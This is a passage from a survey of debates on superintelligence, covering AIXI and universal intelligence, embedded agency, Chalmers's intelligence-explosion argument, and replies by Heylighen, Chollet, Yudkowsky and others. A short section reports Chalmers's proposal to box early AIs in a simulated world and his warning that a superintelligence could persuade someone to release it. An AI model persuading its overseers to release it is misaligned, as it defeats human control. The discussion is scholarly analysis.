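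This "dogmatic" prior makes AIXI treat any deviation from a particular policy as ruinous. AIXI deviates only if it expects almost no reward from following the policy, so otherwise it never gets evidence that the prior is wrong. Suppose the task is to predict a string of binary digits, and the policy gets one digit in three right. This version of AIXI, supposedly a perfect agent, would do worse than someone tossing a coin, who would get about half the digits right.

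Therefore, on any given version of the scale, some AIXIs score arbitrarily close to the bottom. For any policy that a computer can carry out, even doing nothing, there is also a reference machine on which that policy scores almost as high as AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

The problem arises because an agent observes only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can stop it from ever gathering the evidence that would correct the prior. A program that only predicts digits receives the right answer whatever it guessed, so a bad prior causes only a limited number of mistakes. Deliberate exploration helps, but an agent that explores enough to escape every bad prior must also try actions it expects to be disastrous.

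Defenders can reply that nobody would use such a strange reference machine. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had already conceded that rankings can change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly capable agents and simple machines. The lack of an accepted account of which machines are natural weakens this reply. Markus Müller tried to find one by weighting machines according to how easily they simulate one another, but the calculation has no stable solution. Requiring that a machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine still leaves the standard machine to be chosen. Legg and Hutter's formula is exact once someone has chosen a machine, but so far no mathematical argument has settled which one to use.

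### A score that nobody can compute

No program can calculate K for every environment, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Orseau and Ring (2012) point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* that a machine built to AIXI's specification would compute forever and never take an action.

Legg and Hutter answer with a comparison to randomness. Mathematicians call an infinite sequence random if it has no regularity that would let anyone compress it. No finite set of tests can confirm that a sequence is random in this sense, but the definition is better than "passes the usual tests", because somebody could design a regular sequence to pass those. The comparison is a good defence of Υ as a definition, but it is less help to an organisation that is pursuing superintelligence and wants to know whether it has succeeded. For that purpose, Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of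 environments and replacing K with a measure that also counts a program's running time, as the C-Test does.

They deliberately leave efficiency out of the definition. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent because its brain was smaller. By their definition, a huge table of stored answers can be as intelligent as a clever algorithm. Leike and Hutter use such a table to show that computable agents can come as close as one likes to AIXI's score. The agent looks up what AIXI would do for a large number of steps, after which the remaining rewards hardly matter. This shows that the table exists mathematically, but not how to build it.

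### No free lunch

Some critics argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all learning methods do equally well on average across every possible set of data. The AI researcher François Chollet later used the same theorem against the idea of general intelligence.

For example, suppose that all sixteen strings of four binary digits are equally likely and a learner has seen 1, 1, 1. The string must be 1111 or 1110, and the two are still equally likely. A learner that continues the pattern will be right half the time, and so will one that always predicts the opposite. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) states the general result that, with n possible answers, every method is wrong on a fraction (n − 1)/n of the cases it has not seen, the same as blind guessing.

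The no free lunch theorem assumes that all possibilities are equally likely, but Legg and Hutter's weights make them unequal. If 1111 has a shorter program than 1110, it gets more weight, and a learner that predicts another 1 after 111 does better on average. Because almost all possible data is noise, the assumption also implies that the data a learner sees is almost certainly noise. A bound in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) implies that at most one binary string in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than itself. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the assumption "misguided" and absurd for any real situation.

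Whether the theorem matters in practice therefore depends on how much structure real problems have. If they had no more than coin tosses, intelligence would not help with them. Science and everyday learning both suggest that they have plenty. This defence relies on a weighting towards simple environments, which Leike and Hutter showed depends on the reference machine. But escaping the theorem takes only some preference for regularity, which many reference machines would provide.

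### Bodies and societies as environments

The formula can include both a body and a society, which some critics say superintelligence leaves out. An environment is anything whose probabilities a computer can calculate. One environment could give the agent a simulated body, with signals from its skin and muscles, and reward it only while the body is fed and unhurt. Another could put the agent in a village where people trade, lie and bear grudges. Legg and Hutter mention a psychologist's definition of intelligence as whatever a person needs to succeed in a particular culture, and reply that culture is part of the agent's environment. An agent that could not manage a body or deal with other people would score lower.

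But it would lose very few. A village probably takes a much longer program to describe than a coin game does, and every extra bit halves the weight. If the difference is 100 bits, the village's weight is about 10³⁰ times smaller. Medicine, law, friendship and most other things that matter to people belong to worlds like the village. An agent could fail at all of them and still come very close to the maximum score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that people may not score especially well compared with some learning programs, because so much of the human brain is specialised for the human senses.

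Universal intelligence therefore differs from superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which concerns the fields that matter to people. A defender of Bostrom's definition can still score agents by their success in many environments, but drop the universal weights and compare machines with people on a list of those fields.

### An agent outside its world

Even an AIXI with a simulated body would not be embodied the way an animal is. The environment can starve the body or break its legs, but it cannot affect the reasoning that controls the body, because that happens outside the environment. AIXI also has no hypothesis in which its own reasoning is a physical process that something could interrupt. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may take great risks if it cannot recognise that something outside it might alter its memory.

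*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the difference with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees it only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and she is made of the same materials as everything else, so it can change her. AIXI is like Alexei because it has to be larger than any world it models and can do calculations that nothing inside those worlds can do.

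Emmy's position makes it hard to define a good choice for her. Alexei can compare what would happen if he pressed each button. Suppose Emmy can take either five dollars or ten, and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the ten. If she uses standard probability theory to work out what would follow from taking the five, she has to divide by the probability that she takes it. That probability is zero, and zero divided by zero is undefined. People handle such choices without trouble, but Demski and Garrabrant know of no satisfactory theory of how they do it.

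They accept idealised models that nobody could build if those models resemble the real thing in the ways that matter, so they don't object to AIXI for being too slow to run. They doubt that it meets this condition, because AIXI is modelled as outside its world and so never faces some of the problems that an agent inside the world does.

Hutter later examined the complaint with Cole Wyeth in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025). They note that researchers usually assume, without proof, that the simplest repair fails. This repair lets AIXI treat its own actions as one more thing to predict, produced by the same laws as everything else. In one test, the environment returns whichever digit the agent has just chosen, 0 or 1. For some sequences of choices, the repaired agent never becomes reliably confident of this simple rule. An opponent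 would pick these sequences to defeat the agent, which might never produce them itself. With a technical adjustment to its probabilities, the agent does learn every environment that contains no chance. The proof therefore establishes a much narrower failure than researchers usually assume.

Michael Timothy Bennett makes a broader objection in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023). He compares AI theory with René Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. AI theory treats software as the mind and hardware as the body, which he calls "computational dualism". In his model, an interpreter f₂ runs a program f₁, which pursues goals in a world f₃. What happens in that world depends on f₂(f₁). A claim that the program alone is superintelligent is therefore incomplete, because another interpreter could make the same program behave quite differently. Bennett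 sees Leike and Hutter's result as one case of this, with the reference machine as the interpreter.

The objection holds for programs considered in isolation, but researchers can still compare complete systems. A laboratory that runs a program on known computers, with known connections to the world, has specified f₂ as well as f₁. The objection also does not show that intelligence needs anything like an animal's body, since a data centre is physical too.

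Bennett's alternative describes goal-directed behaviour as part of the environment and measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns from examples. It gives an upper bound on intelligence for any physical set-up, and he expects real AI to be "safer, but more limited" than AIXI suggests. The bound still depends on how tasks are weighted, because it assumes they are all equally likely. Bennett defends this assumption as the only impartial choice.

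### Intelligence for an agent that can die

Orseau and Ring had already proposed a definition for agents like Emmy in 2012. They built on the work of Russell, who in the 1990s had defined the best agent as the best program for a given computer with limited time and memory. Russell's program still ran outside the world it acted on. Orseau and Ring moved the agent's code and memory into the environment, where other things could alter or erase them, and then let the environment do the agent's computing as well. In slightly simplified notation, the value of such an agent is:

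V(h) = Σ ρ(s | h) · [γ · u(hs) + V(hs)]

Here h is the agent's history so far, s is a possible next state of the agent, and hs is the history with that state added. The term ρ(s | h) is the probability that the world will turn the agent into s. The function u scores histories by how good they are, and γ sets how much each moment counts. The equation adds up the value of reaching each possible next state and of everything that may follow it. The most intelligent agent is the starting program with the highest value among those up to some maximum length. Its designers choose only that program, and the world then determines what the agent becomes and how much thinking it can do.

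Their illustration is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent begins as a square patch of cells, part of which is its "heart". It scores 1 for every step on which the heart pattern survives and 0 once the pattern is gone. Other patterns drift across the grid and may destroy the heart, so a good agent has to avoid them. This agent has a body in the demanding sense, because it can die and needs something to stay alive. Dreyfus had argued that a machine without needs could not find its way in the human world. The formal definition of intelligence here allows for such a need but does not require it. Orseau and Ring also mention the goal of switching on as many cells as possible across the grid, which an agent could pursue without valuing its own survival.

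Demski and Garrabrant object that this approach relies on a sort of superintelligent designer who surveys reality from outside and picks the best agent to put into it. Orseau and Ring see this as a strength, since they think their equation describes exactly what people who build general AI are trying to do. Builders do choose a starting program and then let the world act on it, but Orseau and Ring readily admit that, unlike the imagined designer, builders live in that world and do not know ρ. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the definition assumes enough to be a useful theory of intelligence. It doesn't even specify where the agent ends. After a few steps the original patch may have moved or merged with its surroundings, and someone has to decide which cells still count as the agent.

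AIXI, the agent at the top of the scale, also cannot represent a world that contains a second AIXI, because its hypotheses cover only computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this with "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that answer questions about machines, including machines that consult the same device. When any definite answer would produce a contradiction, the device answers at random.

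*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses this construction to design ideal agents that predict their own actions along with everything else and can form consistent predictions of one another. In one example, two identical agents must each choose to cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An agent that regards its choice as separate from the world will betray its twin, whereas the paper's agent cooperates because it treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will do.

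These agents, like AIXI, have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the serious limitation of the version of AIXI that uses reflective oracles, because it makes it unclear how such an agent would treat improvements to itself. Good's intelligence explosion depends on machines that gain from better designs, but an agent that can already compute without limit has no obvious use for a faster computer.

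## 2010 to 2012: Chalmers, Heylighen and the brain in a vat

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion takes up a single paragraph, and academic philosophers mostly ignored it for decades. In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers set it out as numbered premises, so anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false. Chalmers and Clark had earlier argued that Otto's notebook is part of his mind. The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* then ran 26 commentaries on *The Singularity*. In one of them, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen argued that a machine cut off from the world could never become superintelligent. Chalmers answered him and the other commentators in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012).

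### From AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will create AI.
2. Once AI exists, it will lead to AI+.
3. Once AI+ exists, it will lead to AI++.

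It follows that there will be AI++. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. He also assumes that no war, ban, lack of interest or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build more such systems.

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, so engineers will eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce a person's behaviour. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have some, should be able to do it faster. Neither argument requires a program that follows explicit rules, so he thinks the premise survives Dreyfus's objections. Other critics say that a perfect copy of someone's behaviour might still lack understanding. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence, for this argument, entirely by behaviour. A critic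 who thinks intelligence includes having a body can reject that measure, but would still have to deal with machines that behaved as if they were superintelligent.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't extendible, because parents can't have more intelligent children by getting better at conceiving them. Simulating brains isn't extendible either, since copying an average brain more exactly doesn't make it more intelligent. But people can usually improve learning algorithms, and Chalmers expects that simulated brains on fast computers would at least help people find better ones.

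His third premise depends on a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose designers who score 100 can build a machine that scores 110. If the thesis holds, that machine can build one that scores at least 121, and the 49th generation will score more than 100 times as much as the original designers. But if each gain is only half the one before, progress levels off, as it could for Good's machine.

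Chalmers thinks diminishing returns of this kind may be the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replies that small differences between designers can lead to huge differences in what they design. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designs nothing of importance. But Turing also had an education in mathematics and colleagues who could build things, so his results don't measure the effect of his intelligence alone.

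### An explosion without "intelligence"

The argument assumes that someone can compare the intelligence of any two systems. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present it in New York. He objected on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that nobody could tell AI, AI+ and AI++ apart without a measure of intelligence. Chalmers points out that the choice of scale can make the argument fail. If machines score 16, 32, 64 and 128, each is twice as intelligent as the last. On a logarithmic scale the same machines score 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the gains shrink from 25 per cent to 20 and then 17.

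He therefore gives a second version that doesn't mention intelligence. It uses a capacity G, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning. G is "self-amplifying" if people can create a system with more G than they have, and if any further increase in a system's G brings at least a proportionate increase in the highest level of G it can create. If the first machine has δ times as much G as its makers, the nth generation has at least δⁿ times as much as they do. H can grow more slowly than G, as long as any given level of H can be reached with enough G.

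This version separates two things that "intelligence" can mean. G is a single adjustable quantity, H is the abilities people care about, and the link between them is a premise that could be false. Chalmers finds the link more plausible for doing science than for being happy, though he adds that a machine with high G might be able to create happy systems without being happy itself. A critic who stresses the body or society can attack the same premise. If understanding people depends on living among them, a machine could keep getting better at rewriting its own code without understanding people any better.

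Chalmers finds one concrete objection to his argument in *The Mystery of David Chalmers* (2012), by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett worries that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it is meant to measure. Chalmers answers that a human-centred measure will at least capture something people care about, so an intelligence explosion on that measure would still matter enormously. He adds that the argument may also work with a less human-centred measure.

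His first answer fits Bostrom's definition, which deliberately concerns the domains that interest people. But a measure can track something people care about and still mislead when applied to a machine. Someone who can multiply large numbers in their head is probably good at other arithmetic puzzles too, whereas a pocket calculator is not. Chalmers acknowledges in the 2010 paper that abilities that go together in people may not go together in artificial systems. A human-centred measure would therefore have to test each ability that matters rather than infer most of them from a few.

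Dennett later made a different objection in a public conversation with Chalmers, which John Brockman published as *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (2019). He agreed that conscious AI is possible in principle, but compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is also possible in principle but would cost too much and be foolish to build. He wanted "smart tools", not artificial colleagues. Chalmers replied that armies and companies would have strong incentives to let AI systems act on their own advice. Those incentives are a reason to expect autonomous machines, but they don't show that anyone should want them.

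### A mind with nothing to adjust to

Heylighen starts from a different idea of intelligence, close to that of Brooks and Dreyfus. He sees it as a continuing process in which an organism and its world adjust to each other. Someone walking over ice puts a foot down, feels it slip, shifts their weight and tries a shorter step. On this view, their intelligence lies in the whole cycle, not just in the brain's calculations between steps.

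The brain in a vat is a philosophical thought experiment in which scientists keep a brain alive in a tank. Heylighen thinks Chalmers's superintelligence is in a similar position, because it has no sensors to observe the world and no effectors, such as hands or wheels, to change it. It can rearrange the information it already has, but it can't test its ideas or collect new facts. A mathematician might get a long way like this, but a doctor would have to give a new drug to somebody to find out whether it works.

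The sealed machine also has no values, because it has no life to maintain and nothing can go well or badly for it. Heylighen considers this an intellectual handicap. An animal's needs direct its attention to food and danger and away from almost everything else. Without values, a machine cannot tell which of its many facts and possible inferences are relevant. Dreyfus had made much the same point with the jockey whose mother had died.

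Chalmers's argument doesn't require a machine like this. He assumes that AI systems will have goals, and he discusses at length how people might instil good ones. He recommends building the first AIs in a simulated world, but as a safety measure, not a premise of his argument. They could have simulated bodies there and live alongside one another.

Heylighen's objection is a bigger problem for the safety measure. To keep the AIs from escaping, Chalmers advises people not to communicate with them or let them have information about human beings. He warns that a superintelligence that could read human texts would soon learn how to persuade somebody to let it out. But if intelligence depends on inherited culture, this rule would deprive the AIs of the only advanced culture available. They would have to develop their own from scratch unless their makers risked sharing ours.

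### The square roots of 100

Heylighen also doubts that a machine could improve itself without limit. Repeating an operation on its own result often produces values that settle toward a fixed number. Starting from 100, for example, repeated square roots give 10, then about 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and 1.15, approaching 1. He expects self-improvement to converge in a similar way.

The example shows that a process applied repeatedly to its own results can approach a limit, but it doesn't show how high such a limit might be. Suppose each step takes the square root and multiplies it by 100. Starting from 100, the sequence runs 1,000, 3,162, 5,623 and so on towards 10,000. If the multiplier is 1,000, the limit is a million. Squaring the number at each step gives no limit. Arithmetic can't show which of these operations resembles a machine redesigning itself. If people score 100 and the limit is 10,000,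 self-improvement converges, as Heylighen expects, and still produces a machine with 100 times the human score.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made the related objection that a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each new generation as better than the last by at least a fixed amount. That makes the argument valid but leaves open whether machines could keep making such improvements. Chalmers accepted that this depends on the proportionality thesis, and he was disappointed that none of the commentators examined it.

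He has no proof that the limit is high, but he argues that it would be very surprising if evolution had come close to the best possible design, since it has produced so few of the possible designs. This is a reasonable guess, and a better guide to the limit than the square roots.

Chalmers adds that speed and numbers might be enough even if no better design exists. He says a being that could achieve in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. But those geniuses relied on huge factories to produce uranium and plutonium for the first atomic bombs, and they tested a bomb. A fast thinker could shorten the calculations, but the factories would still take time to build. As Heylighen's point about effectors implies, a machine can gain only so much from speed, at least when its task involves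 more than thinking.

### "AI can simply build them in"

Several commentators said that intelligence is more than information processing. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield stressed understanding, Heylighen stressed the body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers replied that his argument does not equate intelligence with information processing. Someone who thinks that intelligence is understanding can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" in all three premises. The premises would then be that simulating a brain would produce human-level understanding, that better methods would extend it, and that systems with more understanding would create systems with even more.

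The substitution keeps the argument valid, but each premise becomes a new claim that needs its own support. A system that understands more may not be proportionately better at creating understanding in others. Chalmers discusses a parody of the argument that a teacher suggested to him at a talk in Berkeley. A "superteacher" would surpass every existing teacher at everything teachers do, including training teachers, and could therefore train even better teachers, causing a "teaching explosion". Chalmers doubts that anyone could train the first superteacher, or that a teacher who is 10 per cent better produces pupils who are 10 per cent better at teaching. He notes that designing AI may differ from teaching in these respects. But if a machine has to grow up in a culture to become intelligent, making one will partly involve teaching it, and the parody becomes harder to dismiss.

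Chalmers replies that if bodies and culture are crucial, "AI can simply build them in". Engineers could put an AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or they could simulate the brain together with its physical and cultural environment. The simulation would take more computing power, and in a rough estimate elsewhere in the reply he allows an extra century for embodiment and interaction with the environment. He gives the same kind of answer to the worry that an AI would lack values. As he reads Heylighen, the only reason for this worry is that values require a rich environment, so an AI that has one would not face the problem.

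Chalmers's reply is conditional, so he doesn't concede that a disembodied superintelligence is impossible, but he no longer needs to defend one. Superintelligence remains a coherent goal because he defines it by performance, and a robot that grew up among people could be as superintelligent as a program on a server. Heylighen would have to show that engineers cannot supply a body or a culture, and describing how human intelligence works doesn't show that.

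The reply defends the intelligence explosion less well. However fast a robot's processor is, the robot has to wait for physical events. If each generation needs an upbringing among people, the decades that Chalmers allows for the later steps could pass in one or two generations. A simulation could run faster, but what the AI learned from it about the real world would be only as accurate as the simulation. To discover in a simulated hospital how a new drug affects patients, it would need simulated patients whose bodies reacted as real ones do, and building those would take much of the medical knowledge it was trying to acquire. Heylighen's objections are therefore a stronger argument that superintelligence would arrive slowly than that it could not arrive at all.

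### The Global Brain

Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to emerge from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he calls the Global Brain. The people contribute experience and values, while the machines contribute memory and speed. Unlike a brain in a vat, the network has many sensors and effectors, from telescopes to human hands.

A network like this could meet Bostrom's 2014 definition, which allows for collective superintelligence. It might even meet Chalmers's, because he counts people with "technologically extended minds" as artificial systems, which qualify as AI+ if they are intelligent enough. Chalmers and Heylighen therefore disagree less about whether superintelligence is possible than about whether it requires people. Chalmers expects systems that keep a biological core to be only a first stage, because brains are slow and their structure may limit what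 they can do.

In his reply to the economist Robin Hanson, Chalmers also doubts that society can become superintelligent quickly by existing means. Average scores on IQ tests have risen by about three points per decade, which would add only 90 points in 300 years. Economic and cultural development may be more powerful, but he sees little reason to expect that within centuries it will put society as far ahead of its present level as people are ahead of mice. This is a stronger objection to relying on ordinary progress than to the Global Brain, which would include whatever AI people had built by then.

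Heylighen's alternative depends on people remaining indispensable. A network of people and machines may well outperform a sealed machine, but it might not outperform a network of machines with their own laboratories and robots. People are in the Global Brain because of the work they contribute. If machines learned to do each part of that work, the network could remain superintelligent with fewer and fewer people. Heylighen's best argument that this won't happen is that machines have no values of their own.

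### Borrowed values

Heylighen returned to that subject in August 2026 with *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, which traces values to the need of living things to keep rebuilding themselves or die. Natural selection gave animals many separate mechanisms for telling good from bad, such as a dislike of bitter tastes, which often protects them from poison. Because large language models don't need to rebuild themselves to survive, he concludes that they have no feelings, no goals of their own and no wish to dominate anyone.

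He nevertheless thinks that they can tell what is relevant. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, far too many for any computer to compare. A language model avoids the comparison by choosing a few plausible words at a time. It learned what is plausible from people's writing about what mattered to them, so it absorbed their values along with their knowledge.

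This changes Heylighen's 2012 argument that a machine without a life to maintain could not tell what was relevant. He now accepts that it can, using values borrowed from people who have such a life. Bodies and societies were needed to produce those values, but a machine can use them without having a body. In this respect, the dependence he describes is causal, like the scone's dependence on the oven.

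Heylighen also rejects the orthogonality thesis. In his view, a machine that judged everything by one fixed goal would have too many possibilities to consider, because it would lack the many values that narrow them down. But a machine can learn to narrow them down while pursuing a single goal. By Heylighen's own estimate, a game of chess offers about 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences of moves. AlphaZero, which was trained only to win, learned from games against itself which few are worth examining. Heylighen can fairly reply that the real world is far more complex than chess. That complexity makes the task harder for a machine with one goal, but it doesn't show that the task is impossible.

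Chalmers's robot would not satisfy Heylighen either. He agrees that a robot body could help a machine connect words with things. But the body is made of hard, inert parts and needs little more than a charged battery, so he doubts that it could give rise to feelings. Since he now thinks that machines can solve many problems with borrowed values, his doubt is more about consciousness than performance.

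He still expects self-improvement to bring diminishing returns. He argues that more computing power helps greatly with proofs, programming and chess, but much less with markets, societies and the weather, where reliable information is limited. In such fields, even a very capable AI may not do much better than human experts. If so, no AI could meet a definition of superintelligence that requires it to far outperform people in every field, though one could still meet Arbital's definition, which also accepts the best possible performance.

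Finally, Heylighen argues that language models improved so quickly because they could take in what billions of people had learned over thousands of years, and that they have now absorbed most of it. Further knowledge, he says, has to come from observing the world. He thinks people will do this best together, with the help of AI, robots and scientific instruments, and he again calls the result a Global Brain.

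## 2014 to 2019: whether human intelligence lies in the brain or in civilisation

Chalmers thought that engineers could give an AI a body and a culture if it needed them, while Heylighen expected superhuman intelligence to come from people and machines working together. Each relied on a view about why people are so capable. A better brain might achieve far more if people's abilities come mostly from the brain, but little if they come mostly from language, tools and inherited knowledge, unless those improved too.

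### Three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's 2014 book is compatible with both views, because it describes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many smaller intellects and improves with more members or better organisation. A quality superintelligence thinks at least as fast as a person and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, much as people can do work that other animals cannot.

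The three forms suit different tasks. Ten thousand clerks can check ten thousand contracts in the time one clerk takes to check one, but they cannot choose a chess move ten thousand times faster than one clerk can. Bostrom expects the differences to matter less in the long run, because any of the three could eventually create the others. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, he also thinks machines have large advantages in hardware and software. Their components run about ten million times faster than neurons, and engineers can copy a trained program but not an educated brain.

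Someone who thinks that intelligence belongs to societies can accept collective superintelligence, so the dispute is mainly about superintelligence of quality and how much one better mind could do. Bostrom credits human achievements largely to the design of the brain. A reader in the online discussion *Bostrom flies by an issue that's very important* points to his evidence, which is that isolated hunter-gatherer bands can do far more than any other animal, though they never belonged to a large civilisation. But even a small band has a language, and its older members teach the younger ones how to make a bow and which plants are poisonous, so the example doesn't separate the effects of the brain from those of culture.

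### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued against an intelligence explosion in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI over a long period, but denied that such an AI could then quickly create something greater than itself. In his view, Good's successors imagine a "brain in jar" whose intelligence someone could raise without changing anything around it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

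Chollet begins from the premise that intelligence always fits a particular situation. He cites the no-free-lunch theorem, though it has little force in a world with regularities. He also argues that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, because it comes with reflexes for hands, a sucking mouth and eyes in a moving head.

Yudkowsky agrees that no mind would do well in every possible world, but thinks some minds are more general than others in this one. He compares two predictors of coin tosses. The first always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias. The second uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. After four heads and no tails, for example, it gives tails a probability of one in six. It does almost as well as the first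 predictor on the 73 per cent coin within a few hundred tosses, and it can learn any other bias too. But if heads and tails strictly alternate, it keeps giving heads a probability close to one half, while a person soon sees the pattern.

The coin example gives "more general" a clear meaning without requiring a mind that is good at everything. It does not show how far beyond people the ordering extends in practice. Yudkowsky's other example is that people have walked on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it, and no octopus has. Chollet could accept this example and point out that Apollo needed spacesuits, rockets and about 400,000 workers.

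The essay's second premise is that a brain does little without a body and a culture. Chollet writes that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape", and cites reports of children who grew up in the wild and never learned to speak. Yudkowsky replies that the part of the brain that handles vision develops badly in a child who sees no light, but this does not mean that light contains the instructions for seeing. He argues that brains evolve to depend on whatever is always present. Human children have always had other people around them, so selection did not favour a mind that could develop alone. Engineers may still be able to build one, just as they build cars with wheels although no animal has them.

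This is a good answer to anyone who infers from human childhood that every mind needs a culture, but it doesn't show that a substitute for culture would be easy to provide. Yudkowsky accepts that any learner needs some experience, but objects to inferring "so much that it slows everything down" from "some". How much experience a learner needs is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between chess and medicine.

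Chollet then argues that the environment, not the brain, now limits what people can do. He compares improving a brain alone to speeding up only the conveyor belt in a factory. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago, he says, had no writing and a language of perhaps 5,000 words, and could not have used most of their gifts. He adds that people with exceptional IQs today rarely have exceptional power or solve the great outstanding problems. Yudkowsky objects that human brains are too alike for this to prove much, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's failure to build a rocket was no reason to think that people could not build one.

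He also imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can do no new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that they might speed up progress only fiftyfold, because they would have to wait for their computers. He invented the number for illustration, but his guess implies that he and Chollet both expect bottlenecks outside the brain and disagree about how severe they are.

Finally, Chollet holds that people keep most of their intelligence in civilisation, in books, computers and institutions. He says that civilisation has been improving itself for thousands of years and that its progress is roughly linear. He also argues that no individual could design a mind greater than their own, so no single AI will either. Yudkowsky answers that this last step is a false generalisation, because Deep Blue had already gone further at chess than civilisation had in centuries. He adds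 that the world economy has grown exponentially, though he largely agrees that recent scientific progress has been linear, which he blames on bureaucracy.

Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) report in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that the density of computer chips kept doubling at a steady rate, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This fits Chollet's view that progress gets harder as it advances. It also gives a reason to expect faster progress if machines could do the work of millions of researchers.

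The computer scientist Boaz Barak took a position between the two on his blog, Windows on Theory. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom gives anyone much influence, and mentions the sad life of the child prodigy William James Sidis. But he thinks science has accelerated because it builds its own tools, as when quantum physics led to better computers, which then helped physicists. He also thinks that a simulated population of average people, larger and faster than the real one, would speed up discovery. In Bostrom's terms, that population would combine speed and collective superintelligence.

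The philosopher Magnus Vinding extends the collective argument in *Reflections on Intelligence* (2016). He argues that writers on superintelligence confuse two meanings of "intelligence", the cognitive ability of one mind and the ability to achieve goals in general. People dominate chimpanzees in the second sense, but they do it with language, hands, tools and millions of collaborators. A machine cleverer than any person would still have to outperform the whole economy, including everybody else's machines, before it could dominate people in the same way. This is a strong objection to the idea that one clever machine would automatically be powerful. It is weaker when applied to a large population of machines that work together, and it doesn't explain why chimpanzees, which also have hands and companions, never built an economy.

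### What toddlers have that apes lack

Psychologists have tried to find out what gives people this advantage. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as following a hidden reward or choosing the larger of two amounts. Others were about the social world, such as copying a solution or using somebody's gaze to find a reward. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 per cent right, and the orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tests, the children got about 74 per cent right and both kinds of ape about 35 per cent.

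Tomasello and Moll (2010) argue that if people simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better on both kinds of test. They think people have evolved special skills for learning from one another, which later give them access to their culture's knowledge. The result fits Chollet's view because it suggests that much of the adult advantage in dealing with the physical world comes from culture. It also fits Yudkowsky's view, because the social skills needed for this learning depend on the child's brain.

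The comparison has weaknesses. Frans de Waal and colleagues objected in 2008 that the children worked with members of their own species and the apes did not. That could matter most on the social tests, where subjects have to interpret the experimenter's behaviour. A blog post, *Thinking as a Hobby* (2008), criticises the experimenters for speaking to the children and suggests that silence would have lowered the children's scores, but it reports no experiment. Two-year-olds also have a lot of brain development ahead, so an advantage in general intelligence might appear later.

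Culture without a human brain does not produce human abilities. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their infant son, and continued for nine months. She learned to do many things that he did, but she never spoke.

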